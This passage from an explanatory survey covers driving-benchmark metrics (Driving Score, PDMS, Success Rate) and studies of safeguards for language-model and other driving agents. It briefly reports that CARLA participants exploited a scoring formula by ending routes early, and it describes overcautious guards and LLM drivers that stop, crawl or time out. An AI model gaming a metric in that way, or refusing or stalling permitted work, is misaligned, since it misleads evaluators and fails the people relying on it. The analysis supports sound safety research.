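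The audit used fairly small open-weight models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters for those that take video, so larger models may use the video better. Its Shortcut Score requires a fixed list of options and does not extend directly to free text, so the audit can't show how much of a GPT Score an agent could get without seeing the road. A tester could estimate this by withholding the images and grading the agent's new replies. That check would be particularly useful for action revision, where answers might improve because of the text the safeguard adds, not because the agent uses the images better.

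### Route completion and Driving Score

Closed-loop tests score the drive itself. The simplest measure is route completion, R, the percentage of the route's distance that the car covers. It doesn't account for what happens on the way, so a car that hits a pedestrian and continues to the end still scores 100%.

Driving Score corrects for this by multiplying route completion by an infraction penalty, P, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction:

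Driving Score = R × P.

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition and test suite for the simulator, has calculated P in two ways. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each type of infraction j has a factor pⱼ, and the factors multiply:

P = ∏ pⱼ^nⱼ,

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of that type. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each type has a coefficient cⱼ, and the coefficients add up in the denominator:

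P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ).

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
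| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Exceeding a scenario's time limit | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving too slowly for nearby traffic | Down to 0.70 | Up to 0.40 | Down to 0.71 |

The criteria have no separate entry for cyclists. They end a route early if, for example, the agent takes no action for 180 seconds of simulated time or strays more than 30 metres from the route.

Suppose a car on a 1,000-metre route hits the cyclist, runs a red light and then stops behind a parked lorry after 800 metres. It stays there until the simulator ends the route. Route completion is 80. If the cyclist counts as a vehicle, and leaving aside the penalty for slow driving, the two versions give:

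Version 2.0: 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6

Version 2.1: 80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1

The two versions of the formula give almost the same score for a single infraction, as the table's last column shows, but their scores diverge as infractions accumulate. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because of this difference. According to CARLA, participants had found they could score higher by ending the simulation partway through a route than by trying to finish it.

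The arithmetic shows why. Imagine an agent that hits another vehicle once in every quarter of a route. These are its scores if it stops at the end of each quarter:

| Distance covered | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 13.0 | 26.3 |

Under version 2.0, this agent gets its highest score by stopping halfway. Under version 2.1, its score keeps rising as it drives farther, so it scores better by continuing. CARLA describes the new penalty as linear, but this applies to the sum in the denominator, not to the score as a whole.

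The CARLA team advises against comparing scores from different versions. Older versions remain available, so readers can't tell from a paper's date which version was used. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, for example, ran their 2026 tests on version 2.0.

The overall Driving Score is the average of the route scores, which can differ from average completion multiplied by average penalty. If one car finishes its route with a penalty of 0.5 and another covers half its route without an infraction (a penalty of 1), each scores 50, so the Driving Score is 50. Multiplying the two averages would give 75 × 0.75 = 56.25.

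### Success Rate and the harmonic mean

Success Rate is the share of routes that a car completes without a disqualifying failure. Which failures disqualify a route depends on the benchmark. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call it the fraction of routes "completed cleanly", but their results show that a route with infractions can still count as a success. Without their safeguard, TransFuser v6 drove too slowly on 72.3% of routes and succeeded on at least 70.7%, so at least 43% of routes were both slow and successful.

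Success Rate gives no credit for partial success. Suppose the car in the example above also drives nine other routes perfectly. Its Driving Score under version 2.0 is (900 + 33.6) / 10 = 93.4, and its Success Rate is 90%. If a safeguard prevents the collision with the cyclist but the car still runs the red light and gets stuck, the Driving Score rises to 95.6, while the Success Rate stays at 90% because the car doesn't finish that route.

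Patiño Idarraga and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean,

HM = 2·DS·SR / (DS + SR),

where DS is Driving Score and SR is Success Rate. A harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average does. With scores of 90 and 30, it is 45, while the ordinary average is 60. They chose it so that an agent could not get a high result by rushing through routes and colliding, or by driving so cautiously that it never arrived.

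In the ten-route example, the harmonic mean rises from 91.6 to 92.7 when the safeguard prevents the collision. It rises less than the Driving Score because it also depends on the Success Rate, which limits the increase.

A single combined number can also hide a difference between agents. On the unfamiliar scenes of the benchmark Fail2Drive, the driving network BevAD has a Driving Score of 82.3 and a Success Rate of 68.7%. TransFuser v6 has a lower Driving Score, 79.5, but a higher Success Rate, 70.7%. The harmonic means of the two scores are nearly equal, at 74.9 for BevAD and 74.8 for TransFuser v6. Reporting all three numbers keeps the difference visible.

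### NAVSIM's PDMS

NAVSIM uses the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which grades a four-second plan instead of a whole route. The agent plans once, and a simulator moves the car along that plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score combines five parts:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the parts as follows:

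- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 without such a collision, 0.5 after one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise. At-fault collisions include hitting anything with the front of the car.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the whole car stays on drivable ground and 0 if any corner leaves it.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision and 0 if it doesn't.
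- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress as a fraction of what a search estimates it could safely have made, from 0 to 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if measures such as acceleration stay within set limits and 0 if they don't.

The first two parts multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that hits the cyclist scores zero however much progress it makes. Among plans that avoid this, progress counts as much as keeping a safe time margin.

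PDMS can also score the three short replies to the cyclist if we treat them as plans. Suppose slowing and yielding gets 0.9 for progress and full marks for everything else. Its PDMS is (5 + 4.5 + 2) / 12 = 0.96. If stopping abruptly gets 0.3 for progress and fails the comfort test, it scores (5 + 1.5) / 12 = 0.54. Continuing into the cyclist scores 0. Unlike word overlap, PDMS clearly separates stopping from continuing, and it penalizes the stop for being more abrupt and lasting longer than necessary.

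PDMS compares the agent's progress with a safe upper bound, so waiting lowers the score only slightly if no safe plan could have gone far.

As with the accident questions, a score can be high because the scenes require little attention to the road. On unfiltered scenes, a car that kept its speed and direction averaged a PDMS of 78.7 out of 100, compared with 90.9 for the human driver. Dauner and colleagues therefore removed scenes where this car scored above 80, and scenes where the human scored below 80, often because of annotation errors. On the remaining training scenes, the car scored 22.4 and the human 94.9.

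### Collisions are already part of the driving scores

Driving Score and PDMS both include collisions, so neither measures task performance independently of safety. In the worked route, preventing the collision with the cyclist raises the Driving Score from 33.6 to 56.0 under version 2.0, even though the car gets no farther and still runs the red light. When a paper reports fewer collisions and a higher Driving Score, the higher score may come only from the drop in collisions.

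The score depends only partly on safety, because its other parts can outweigh safety. *VeriDrive* reports a PDMS of 93.95 for the planner TrajHF and 93.40 for VeriDrive. TrajHF does slightly worse on at-fault collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but it scores higher overall because it makes more progress (90.39 against VeriDrive's 88.63).

To find out how much a safeguard reduces task performance, a tester therefore needs route completion, time taken, and each type of infraction as well as the total score. Route completion itself partly depends on safety, because a collision can leave a car stuck, as Koran and colleagues found in many of their blocked runs. A safeguard that prevents the collision may increase the distance covered without making the agent any better at the rest of the drive.

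## The view that a good safeguard improves both

On this view, an accident and a poor answer often have the same cause. If the agent proposes to hold its speed because it hasn't noticed a cyclist, its action is unsafe and its answer is wrong. A safeguard that points out the cyclist gives the agent a chance to correct both, since in a dangerous scene the action that avoids the accident is usually also the one in the reference answer.

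The argument works only if a collision lowers the task score. Pham (2026) tested this condition in *Successful but Unsafe*, a study of indoor navigation, where agents follow written directions through simulated buildings. Such tests commonly let an agent slide along a wall or furniture after bumping into it. Pham also ran them with sliding switched off, so that contact blocked the agent, and added a guard that vetoes a risky step forward, makes an escape manoeuvre and then returns control to the agent.

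When contact blocked movement, the guard reduced steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised the success rates of five agents by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. When agents could slide past obstacles, success rates stayed the same, but the share of successes without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. The guard therefore improved one score or both, depending on how the test treated a collision. Driving is closer to the blocking version, because a car can't slide past a cyclist it has hit.

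Besides preventing a bad action, the safeguard must also lead to a good one. Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing to act can cause an accident when a car is approaching an obstacle at speed. In their simple driving simulation, a language model reads a written description of the obstacles and steers a car that moves at constant speed. One safeguard ended the run when it detected danger, while another, ReGuard, supplied a steering action that led away from it.

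Pandya and colleagues tried both with three language models, and ReGuard gave the highest success rate each time. The safeguard that ended the run had the fewest failures, but its success rate was no higher than with no safeguard. Its failure rate was low partly because the simulation stopped before a crash could happen. Adding a separately trained recovery action to this safeguard helped little. The safeguard had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a collision, so it often detected danger too late for the car to steer away.

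Training can also improve rule compliance and action accuracy together. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a driving agent with feedback from traffic rules. On simulator data not used in training, the agent predicted actions more accurately, and its overall rule pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Their method retrains the agent, so it is not a safeguard.

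### SafeAuto: traffic rules as weighted formulas

*SafeAuto* adds one safeguard to a language-model driver, a check of the proposed action against traffic rules. It also adds a training method that improves the driver's predictions of numbers and a step that retrieves similar past drives as examples.

The check uses predicates, which are statements that are true or false in a given scene. They describe the traffic lights and signs found by an object detector, what the agent has proposed, or how the car has been moving. The system has 35 formulas linking predicates to actions for BDD-X, a collection of recorded drives with descriptions of what the car did and why. One formula rules out accelerating at a red light.

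Each formula has a weight, learned from real and simulated examples. The probability of a possible action x is

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ w_f · n_f(x)),

where w_f is the weight of formula f, n_f(x) is the number of times the formula holds if the car takes action x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The check selects the most probable action.

The sum also includes weighted formulas for the agent's proposal, such as "if the agent proposes accelerating, accelerate". Suppose this formula has a weight of 1, the red-light formula has a weight of 3, and the other formulas favour neither action. If the agent proposes accelerating at a red light, accelerating satisfies only the agent's formula and stopping satisfies only the red-light formula. Stopping is then e^(3−1), or about 7.4, times as probable as accelerating. Without a red light, the same proposal makes accelerating more probable than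 stopping.

If the selected action contradicts the proposal, SafeAuto adds a sentence such as "The ego vehicle [the agent's own car] should stop" to the question, and the agent answers again. On multiple-choice questions from the DriveLM benchmark, SafeAuto removes the conflicting options and asks the agent to choose from the rest.

The complete system answered 74.60% of the DriveLM questions about speed and steering correctly, 13 percentage points more than an earlier agent. Most of that gain came from the retrieved examples. The table compares the system with and without the rule check to isolate the check's effect.

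| Dataset | Measure | Without rule check | With rule check | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-X | Correct actions | 91.00% | 92.18% | +1.18 |
| BDD-X | Rule violations | 5.90% | 4.50% | −1.40 |
| DriveLM | Correct actions | 74.01% | 74.60% | +0.59 |
| DriveLM | Rule violations | 1.03% | 0.75% | −0.28 |

Both measures improved on both datasets, but the changes were small. On the 2,123 test conversations from BDD-X, the check produced about 25 more correct actions and 30 fewer violations. On the 685 from DriveLM, it produced about four more correct actions and two fewer violations. Without the retrieved examples, the check raised accuracy on DriveLM by 3.65 points (from 63.21% to 66.86%), more than it did with them. On BDD-X it raised accuracy by 1.03 points (from 61.94% to 62.97%), slightly less than with them.

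It makes sense that the two measures move together here, because the reference answers on BDD-X describe what human drivers did. People usually stop at red lights, so correcting an answer to follow the rules often brings it closer to the reference. But breaking a rule does not always cause an accident, and no accident can result from the car's actions in these recordings. The check also made almost no difference to the agent's speed predictions on BDD-X, partly because it changes so few cases. The root-mean-square error was 0.65 metres per second with and without it.

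The rules for BDD-X also leave out other road users. On the narrow street with the cyclist and the parked van, there is no light or sign to detect, but one rule about the car's recent motion applies. If the car has been holding its speed, that rule favours carrying on or accelerating, so the check would support driving into the cyclist's path.

### GuardAD: a second attempt with more information

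GuardAD, the safeguard of Zhang and colleagues, adds predicates about other road users and a memory of the last few steps. From the perception software's list of objects and the agent's output, GuardAD sets predicates of four kinds, covering:

- the action the agent proposes
- traffic lights and signs
- whether a road user is present in a particular region around the car
- how that road user is moving

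Rules then turn predicates into constraints. Each rule has the form

P₁ and P₂ and … ⇒ z,

which means that constraint z becomes active if all the predicates on the left are true of some object in the scene. For the cyclist, "bicycle approaching, front centre" is enough by itself to activate "decelerate or stop". The set of active constraints at time t is Zₜ.

GuardAD then compares candidate sets of constraints with the recent history. For a candidate set Ẑ, it calculates

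Ψ = Σ wₖ · fₖ(Zₜ₋₄, …, Zₜ₋₁, Ẑ),

where fₖ is the number of ways in which the last four steps and the candidate satisfy rule k, and wₖ is that rule's weight. The probability of the candidate is proportional to exp(Ψ).

Suppose low sun hides the cyclist from the perception software for a moment, after the constraint was active in three of the last four steps. Imagine two rules about such sequences. One, with a weight of 0.8, favours keeping a constraint for each earlier step in which it was active. The other, with a weight of 0.5, favours dropping it for each step in which it was not. Keeping "decelerate or stop" gives Ψ = 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, while dropping it gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If these are the only candidates, the constraint stays active with a probability of

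e^2.4 / (e^2.4 + e^0.5) = 0.87.

The car would still have to slow down, even though the cyclist is missing from the latest list of objects.

It is less clear what happens when the cyclist first appears. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as refining the constraints found in the current image, but their formula includes only the preceding steps. If a new constraint took effect one step late, and steps were half a second apart, the car and the cyclist would be 6.5 metres closer by then.

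GuardAD next tests whether the proposed action satisfies the constraints:

δ = 1 if the action violates any constraint in Ẑ, and 0 otherwise.

If δ is 0, the original answer goes through unchanged. "Hold speed" violates the cyclist constraint, so δ is 1 and action revision begins, which adds some delay. The agent chooses again after receiving a sentence from GPT-4o that warns of an approaching bicycle and allows only slowing down or stopping. If the agent then answers that the car should slow down for the cyclist, a grading model could both judge the accident avoided and score the answer higher.

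### Results on accident videos

Zhang and colleagues used the accident videos of *VRU-Accident* to test GuardAD, SafeAuto and two safeguards from robotics, RoboFactory and Code-as-Monitor. The table shows the results for GuardAD and SafeAuto, with judged accident rates in per cent. The last column is in percentage points for accident rates and score points for answers.

| Agent | Measure | No safeguard | SafeAuto | GuardAD | Change with GuardAD |
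|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | Accident rate, GPT-4o | 64.13 | 56.14 | 35.61 | −28.52 |
| DriveLM | Accident rate, Qwen-3 | 81.28 | 61.89 | 32.80 | −48.48 |
| DriveLM | GPT Score | 42.42 | 49.76 | 52.21 | +9.79 |
| DriveLM | Qwen Score | 17.99 | 33.83 | 42.36 | +24.37 |
| Dolphins | Accident rate, GPT-4o | 89.33 | 67.17 | 32.50 | −56.83 |
| Dolphins | Accident rate, Qwen-3 | 92.35 | 75.55 | 41.44 | −50.91 |
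| Dolphins | GPT Score | 47.69 | 52.12 | 54.72 | +7.03 |
| Dolphins | Qwen Score | 10.05 | 35.43 | 49.70 | +39.65 |
| EM-VLM4AD | Accident rate, GPT-4o | 53.92 | 50.01 | 43.05 | −10.87 |
| EM-VLM4AD | Accident rate, Qwen-3 | 56.33 | 52.78 | 49.09 | −7.24 |
| EM-VLM4AD | GPT Score | 61.47 | 63.96 | 65.19 | +3.72 |
| EM-VLM4AD | Qwen Score | 46.00 | 49.92 | 51.37 | +5.37 |

Averaged over the three agents, GuardAD lowers the GPT-judged accident rate by 32.07 percentage points, a relative fall of 46%, and raises the GPT Score by 6.85 points. The paper's abstract gives both changes with a per cent sign, but they are differences in points. With Qwen-3 as the judge, the accident rate falls by 35.54 percentage points on average and the score rises by 23.13 points.

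The other three safeguards have much smaller effects. On average, they lower the GPT-judged accident rate by 5.34 percentage points and raise the GPT Score by 2.08 points. SafeAuto accounts for most of the accident reduction, lowering the rate by an average of 11.35 percentage points, compared with about 2.3 for the two robotics safeguards.

According to both judges, all 12 combinations of agent and safeguard have fewer judged accidents and better answers than the agent alone. This is the best evidence for the view that a good safeguard improves both, though some of the changes are negligible. For example, Code-as-Monitor lowers EM-VLM4AD's GPT-judged accident rate by 0.11 percentage points and raises its GPT Score by 0.04.

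GPT-4o writes GuardAD's added text and also grades the result, so its grades might be biased towards its own wording. This bias can't be the main explanation for the changes, because the average changes are even larger when Qwen-3, which did not write the text, does the grading.

Under both judges, EM-VLM4AD has the lowest accident rate of the three agents without a safeguard and the highest with GuardAD. One possible explanation is that the added text largely determines the revised action, and that EM-VLM4AD follows it less readily than the other two agents. If so, an agent's final accident rate would depend more on how well it follows a constraint than on how well it drove without one.

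Zhang and colleagues also tested DriveLM against three kinds of attack designed to mislead it. The GPT-judged accident rate rose to 81–83% without a safeguard and to 51–53% with GuardAD. These figures are weak evidence until a pattern in the results is explained. Without a safeguard and with each of the four safeguards, every rate under attack is higher than the matching rate without an attack by a whole number of percentage points, from 14 to 19. Fifteen separately measured rates with two decimal places would almost never show this pattern by chance.

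### Which accidents GuardAD prevents

A safeguard that works by supplying facts should mostly prevent accidents related to those facts. Zhang and colleagues sorted DriveLM's remaining GPT-judged accidents into four types. The counts appear to be out of 10,000, so 100 failures equal one percentage point.

| Type of failure | No safeguard | SafeAuto | GuardAD | Relative change with GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
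| Another road user suddenly appears or changes course | 1,316 | 1,178 | 451 | −66% |
| The agent breaks a traffic rule | 1,395 | 617 | 369 | −74% |
| The agent makes an unsafe choice without either of these causes | 1,302 | 1,363 | 1,055 | −19% |
| Other, such as misidentified objects or unclear instructions | 2,400 | 2,456 | 1,685 | −30% |
| Total | 6,413 | 5,614 | 3,560 | −44% |

The pattern largely fits the explanation. SafeAuto's rules cover signs and signals, and it reduces rule violations by 56% but failures involving sudden road users by only 10%. GuardAD also has rules about cyclists, pedestrians and other vehicles, and it reduces these failures by 66%. DriveLM has slightly more of these failures with either of the two robotics safeguards than on its own.

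Sudden road users account for 865 of the 2,853 failures that GuardAD removes, or 30%. Rule violations account for another 36%. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize that sudden road users cause 20.99% of SafeAuto's remaining accidents and 12.67% of GuardAD's. Those shares understate the difference because GuardAD has fewer accidents of every type. Sudden road users cause 62% fewer accidents with GuardAD than with SafeAuto.

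It is harder to tell how much the memory contributes. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of past steps, four steps gave the lowest GPT-judged accident rate and the highest GPT Score. But GuardAD outperformed SafeAuto even with a memory of one step, so a longer memory can't explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues did not break down these results by type of failure, so it is unclear whether memory is particularly useful for responding to road users who appear suddenly.

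The remaining 1,055 failures also fit the explanation. In these, the agent makes a poor decision, but there is no broken rule or sudden road user for GuardAD to detect, and the safeguard helps least. Zhang and colleagues plan to add predicates for such errors.

### Ordinary driving questions

A safeguard has many mistakes to correct in accident videos. On the ordinary questions of the DriveLM benchmark, GuardAD raises the GPT Score by 2.97 points for the DriveLM agent, 4.00 for Dolphins and 2.02 for EM-VLM4AD. The average gain is 3.00 points in GPT Score and 3.07 in Qwen Score. These gains are evidence that GuardAD does not damage ordinary answers, but Zhang and colleagues give no accident rate for this benchmark, so the results do not show that it improves both safety and performance in ordinary driving.

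Even the gain in answers is hard to interpret without knowing how often GuardAD intervened. It changes an answer only after detecting a violation, so

average gain = share of answers revised × average gain per revised answer.

The paper does not report what share of answers the safeguard revised. A gain of 3 points could come from revising 10% of answers and improving each by 30 points, which would suggest rare but valuable corrections, or from revising half of them and improving each by 6 points. A safeguard that intervened that often in ordinary scenes would probably make many unnecessary interventions, even if the added text improved the answers.

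### Whether the added hint explains the gain

One objection is that GuardAD gives the agent the answer. A sentence that names the approaching bicycle and permits only deceleration or stopping contains much of what earns a high grade. The agent could repeat it and improve on both measures without understanding the street any better. Korkut and colleagues found that models answered almost half of the multiple-choice questions in *VRU-Accident* from the text alone, which makes this more plausible.

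Zhang and colleagues ran ablations on the accident videos with the DriveLM agent, removing or replacing one part of GuardAD in each test. Two versions had only some of the predicates. A third, called constrained selection, had all of them but did not prompt the agent again. GPT-4o is the judge in the table, and the brackets show the change from the agent without a safeguard.

| Version | Judged accident rate, % (change in percentage points) | GPT Score (change in points) |
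|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.13 | 42.42 |
| Only predicates about the agent's own car and traffic rules | 48.32 (−15.81) | 51.41 (+8.99) |
| Only predicates about other road users | 53.47 (−10.66) | 51.13 (+8.71) |
| Constrained selection | 40.26 (−23.87) | 51.24 (+8.82) |
| Full GuardAD | 35.61 (−28.52) | 52.21 (+9.79) |

Constrained selection picks the permitted action that the agent scores highest. Suppose the agent gives "hold speed" a probability of 50%, "accelerate" 25%, "decelerate" 15% and "stop" 10%. The cyclist constraint removes the first two, so the car decelerates. This version never shows the agent a hint, yet it achieves 84% of the full reduction in judged accidents and 90% of the gain in GPT Score. With Qwen-3 as the judge, the figures are 72% and 83%. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the agent repeating the safeguard's words.

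The knowledge still comes from GuardAD's perception software and rules. This hardly matters to a passenger, because the car avoids the cyclist either way, but it matters to anyone who takes the higher score as evidence that the language model itself now drives better.

In the tests with fewer predicates, either group of predicates alone produces about 90% of the gain in GPT Score, but only 55% or 37% of the reduction in judged accidents. The accident rate therefore depends much more on which dangers the rules cover. The reductions from the two groups add up to 26.47 percentage points, close to the 28.52 from using both, which suggests that they mostly prevent different accidents. The pattern is weaker in Qwen-3's verdicts. The objection applies more strongly to GPT Score than to the accident rate, because the agent can get most of the gain in score from almost any set of constraints.

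Fewer judged accidents don't automatically lead to better answers, since a version of GuardAD that forces a stop has even fewer accidents but a lower answer score. However, none of the tests gives the agent a vague warning to be careful or a constraint from a different scene. Such a test would show how much any warning helps, relevant or not.

Li and colleagues' simulation provides a different check on the hint objection because it scores the agent's driving, not its wording. They gave LMDrive written facts about distances, speeds and traffic signals without retraining it, and used words such as "but" to connect those facts to the route instruction. The Driving Score rose by about 10 points, a relative increase of 31.1%. The same facts without the connecting words raised it by 6.17 points, so most of the gain came from the information itself and about 39% from the phrasing, with a 95% interval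 from 7% to 71%. The benefit persisted with distance errors of up to 5 metres and when the text left out 20% of other road users.

Results differed widely between routes, which the average doesn't show. Of the 16 routes, five improved and seven got worse by more than half a point, while four changed little. Supplying facts helped a lot on a few routes and little or not at all on most. Because Driving Score includes collisions, a higher score doesn't show that the car both had fewer accidents and got further. Zhang and colleagues also report improvements in a simulator and in a laboratory-vehicle test, but their ablations cover only the accident videos.

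Pandya and colleagues report failures and successes separately, in a test where the safeguard, ReGuard, could only give advice. A language model played a human driver, and ReGuard gave it a sentence of advice when its intended action looked unsafe. With advice, the share of runs that ended in failure fell 29.3 percentage points, from 54.7% to 25.4%, while the share that safely reached the goal rose 19.3 points, from 44.9% to 64.2%. About a tenth of the runs with advice ended in neither. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell by 10.7 points and successes rose by 15.2.

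Both measures improved with both drivers, but Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action, calculated by a controller with access to the exact state of the simulated world. The test therefore shows that good advice can improve safety and task performance together, but not that a safeguard can derive that advice from camera images.

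## The view that fewer accidents are paid for in performance

Many safeguards can only forbid an action or slow the car down, though ReGuard can steer it around an obstacle. Blocking or slowing the car may prevent a collision if the agent's plan was dangerous, but can only reduce progress if the plan was safe. No safeguard can distinguish the two cases perfectly, so on this view greater safety means somewhat lower performance.

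How much a safeguard reduces performance depends heavily on how rare danger is. Suppose one decision in 1,000 would lead to a collision, and a safeguard prevents 90% of those collisions but also stops the car in 1% of safe situations. Over 100,000 decisions, it prevents 90 collisions and makes 999 unnecessary stops, about 11 for each collision prevented. A more sensitive setting might prevent five more collisions, but if it doubles the unnecessary stops, it adds another 999.

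GuardAD's results on accident videos count against the strongest version of this view, that every reduction in accidents lowers performance. It is still plausible that a safeguard first reduces accidents and improves performance by correcting obvious mistakes, but then lowers performance because it must be more restrictive to prevent the remaining accidents.

### Forcing a stop

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of GuardAD that responds to a violation with a forced stop instead of prompting DriveLM to choose again. The rest of GuardAD is unchanged, so the comparison isolates the effect of the response.

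| Reply to a violation | Judged accident rate, GPT-4o | GPT Score | Judged accident rate, Qwen-3 | Qwen Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.13% | 42.42 | 81.28% | 17.99 |
| Action revision | 35.61% | 52.21 | 32.80% | 42.36 |
| Forced stop | 28.74% | 38.16 | 30.17% | 14.56 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the forced stop lowers the accident rate by 35.39 percentage points, a relative fall of 55%, and lowers the GPT Score by 4.26 points. Compared with action revision, its accident rate is 6.87 percentage points lower, but its answer score is also 14.05 points lower. With Qwen-3 as the judge, this trade-off looks much worse, with an accident rate 2.63 percentage points lower and a score 27.80 points lower.

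The forced stop is probably safer because DriveLM can't override it by holding its speed or giving an answer too vague to count as slowing down. Even with the forced stop, 28.74% of cases count as accidents, either because GuardAD detected no violation or because GPT-4o judged that the cautious action would not have prevented the accident. A stricter response would do little about missed violations, which need better detection.

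The fall in answer score is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to overly conservative behaviour that makes the car less able to complete its task. But every video contains an accident, so stopping is seldom a bad choice. The score may have fallen because a bare command to stop leaves out things a grader rewards, such as naming the cyclist or explaining when to set off again. In that case, the loss is mostly in the quality of the text. A forced stop could interfere with the driving task much more in ordinary traffic, where it would often be unnecessary, but Zhang and colleagues tested this version only on the accident videos.

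### A guard that can only slow the car

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard provides better evidence about the loss of performance in driving, because their simulated car has to complete routes. However, its driver, TransFuser v6, is not a language model.

The guard has five rules. Four set an upper limit on u, which is throttle minus brake. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth narrows the steering range as the car goes faster, to keep it from losing grip in a turn.

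For an obstacle moving in the same direction as the car, the collision rule requires a gap of at least

v² / 2a − v₀² / 2a₀ + vδ,

where v and v₀ are the speeds of the car and the obstacle, a and a₀ are their assumed braking rates, and δ is the delay before the car's brakes act. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second follows a lorry at 8, both can brake at 6.5 metres per second squared, and δ is 0.2 seconds. The car needs 7.7 − 4.9 + 2.0 = 4.8 metres. If the lorry is standing still, it needs 9.7 metres.

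The guard detects obstacles in two ways. One identifies objects in the camera images and uses radar to measure their speed. The other uses radar alone to detect anything solid, including objects the network has never learned to recognize. Each method produces a limit, and the guard applies the stricter one. In one test scene, the guard stopped the car from driving into a wall painted to look like open road.

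For a red light at distance d, the guard first calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop,

v_stop = √(2ad),

and then sets the limit

u ≤ (v_stop − v) / v_c,

where v_c is a constant that converts a difference in speed into a throttle or brake command, and the result stays between −1 and 1. Take a car at 8 metres per second, with illustrative values of 4 metres per second squared for a and 5 metres per second for v_c. At 12 metres from the light, v_stop is 9.8 and the car may use up to 0.36 of its throttle. At 6 metres, v_stop is 6.9 and the limit is −0.21, so the car must brake.

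A lower value of *a* makes the guard more cautious. At 8 metres per second, a car has to start braking 8 metres from the light if *a* is 4, and 16 metres from it if *a* is 2. The lower value leaves a margin for wet roads or worn brakes, but it slows the car earlier on every approach, including the many on which it would have stopped comfortably anyway.

The guard's rules can only lower u or reduce the steering, so it never adds throttle or steers around anything. It also blocks all throttle whenever an obstacle on the planned path isn't clearly pulling away, which probably makes the car slow in queues and behind other traffic.

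Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, whose routes average 219 metres and contain rare hazards. The table shows the share of routes with each kind of failure.

| Failure | Without guard | With guard | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% | −3.3 | −52% |
| Collision with the fixed surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% | −7.3 | −49% |
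| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% | −1.4 | −30% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% | +19.7 | +27% |

Timeouts also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Per 100 routes, the guard removed about 12 collisions across the three kinds, roughly two for each extra timeout, but 20 more routes had slow driving. The percentages fit 300 runs in each condition, three on each of the 100 routes. Vehicle collisions would then have fallen from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance, while collisions with the surroundings fell from 45 to 23.

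A timeout is more serious than slow driving, because TransFuser v6 often completes a route despite driving too slowly, while a timeout means that it doesn't arrive. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues trace the added timeouts to cases where the planner takes the car into the oncoming lane. No forward movement satisfies the rules there, and the guard can reject the planner's path but can't propose a different one, so it stops the car, which waits until time runs out.

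These results support the weaker version of the view. Every intervention takes time, but preventing a collision can also let the vehicle complete a route it would otherwise have failed. The Success Rate rose on unfamiliar scenes and fell slightly on familiar ones.

### Language-model drivers that stop, crawl or brake

Pandya and colleagues used LlamaGuard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, as the safeguard that ended runs in their driving simulation. They retrained it on 200,000 examples from the simulation. Each run could end in success, failure or neither. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate but did not raise the success rate, because halting only moves runs from failure to neither. On a real road, the car would still have to brake or steer, and either could fail.

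Language models can also be overcautious without a safeguard. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two small language models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B, as drivers on simulated highways. At each step, the model received the car's speed and the time to collision in three lanes, then chose whether to speed up, slow down, carry on or change lanes. The prompt prioritized safety but set a target speed of around 30 metres per second when safe. For comparison, the researchers trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning, with rewards for speed and penalties for collisions.

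The speed score runs from 0 at an average of 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, so it is easy to convert back into a speed. The table shows 100 runs per driver on a highway and on a road with merging traffic.

| Road | Driver | Runs without a collision | Speed score | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Reinforcement learning | 79% | 0.64 | 26.4 m/s |
| Highway | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 0.05 | 20.5 m/s |
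| Highway | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 0.26 | 22.6 m/s |
| Merge | Reinforcement learning | 73% | 0.74 | 27.4 m/s |
| Merge | Gemma3-12B | 75% | 0.14 | 21.4 m/s |
| Merge | Qwen3-14B | 31% | 0.56 | 25.6 m/s |

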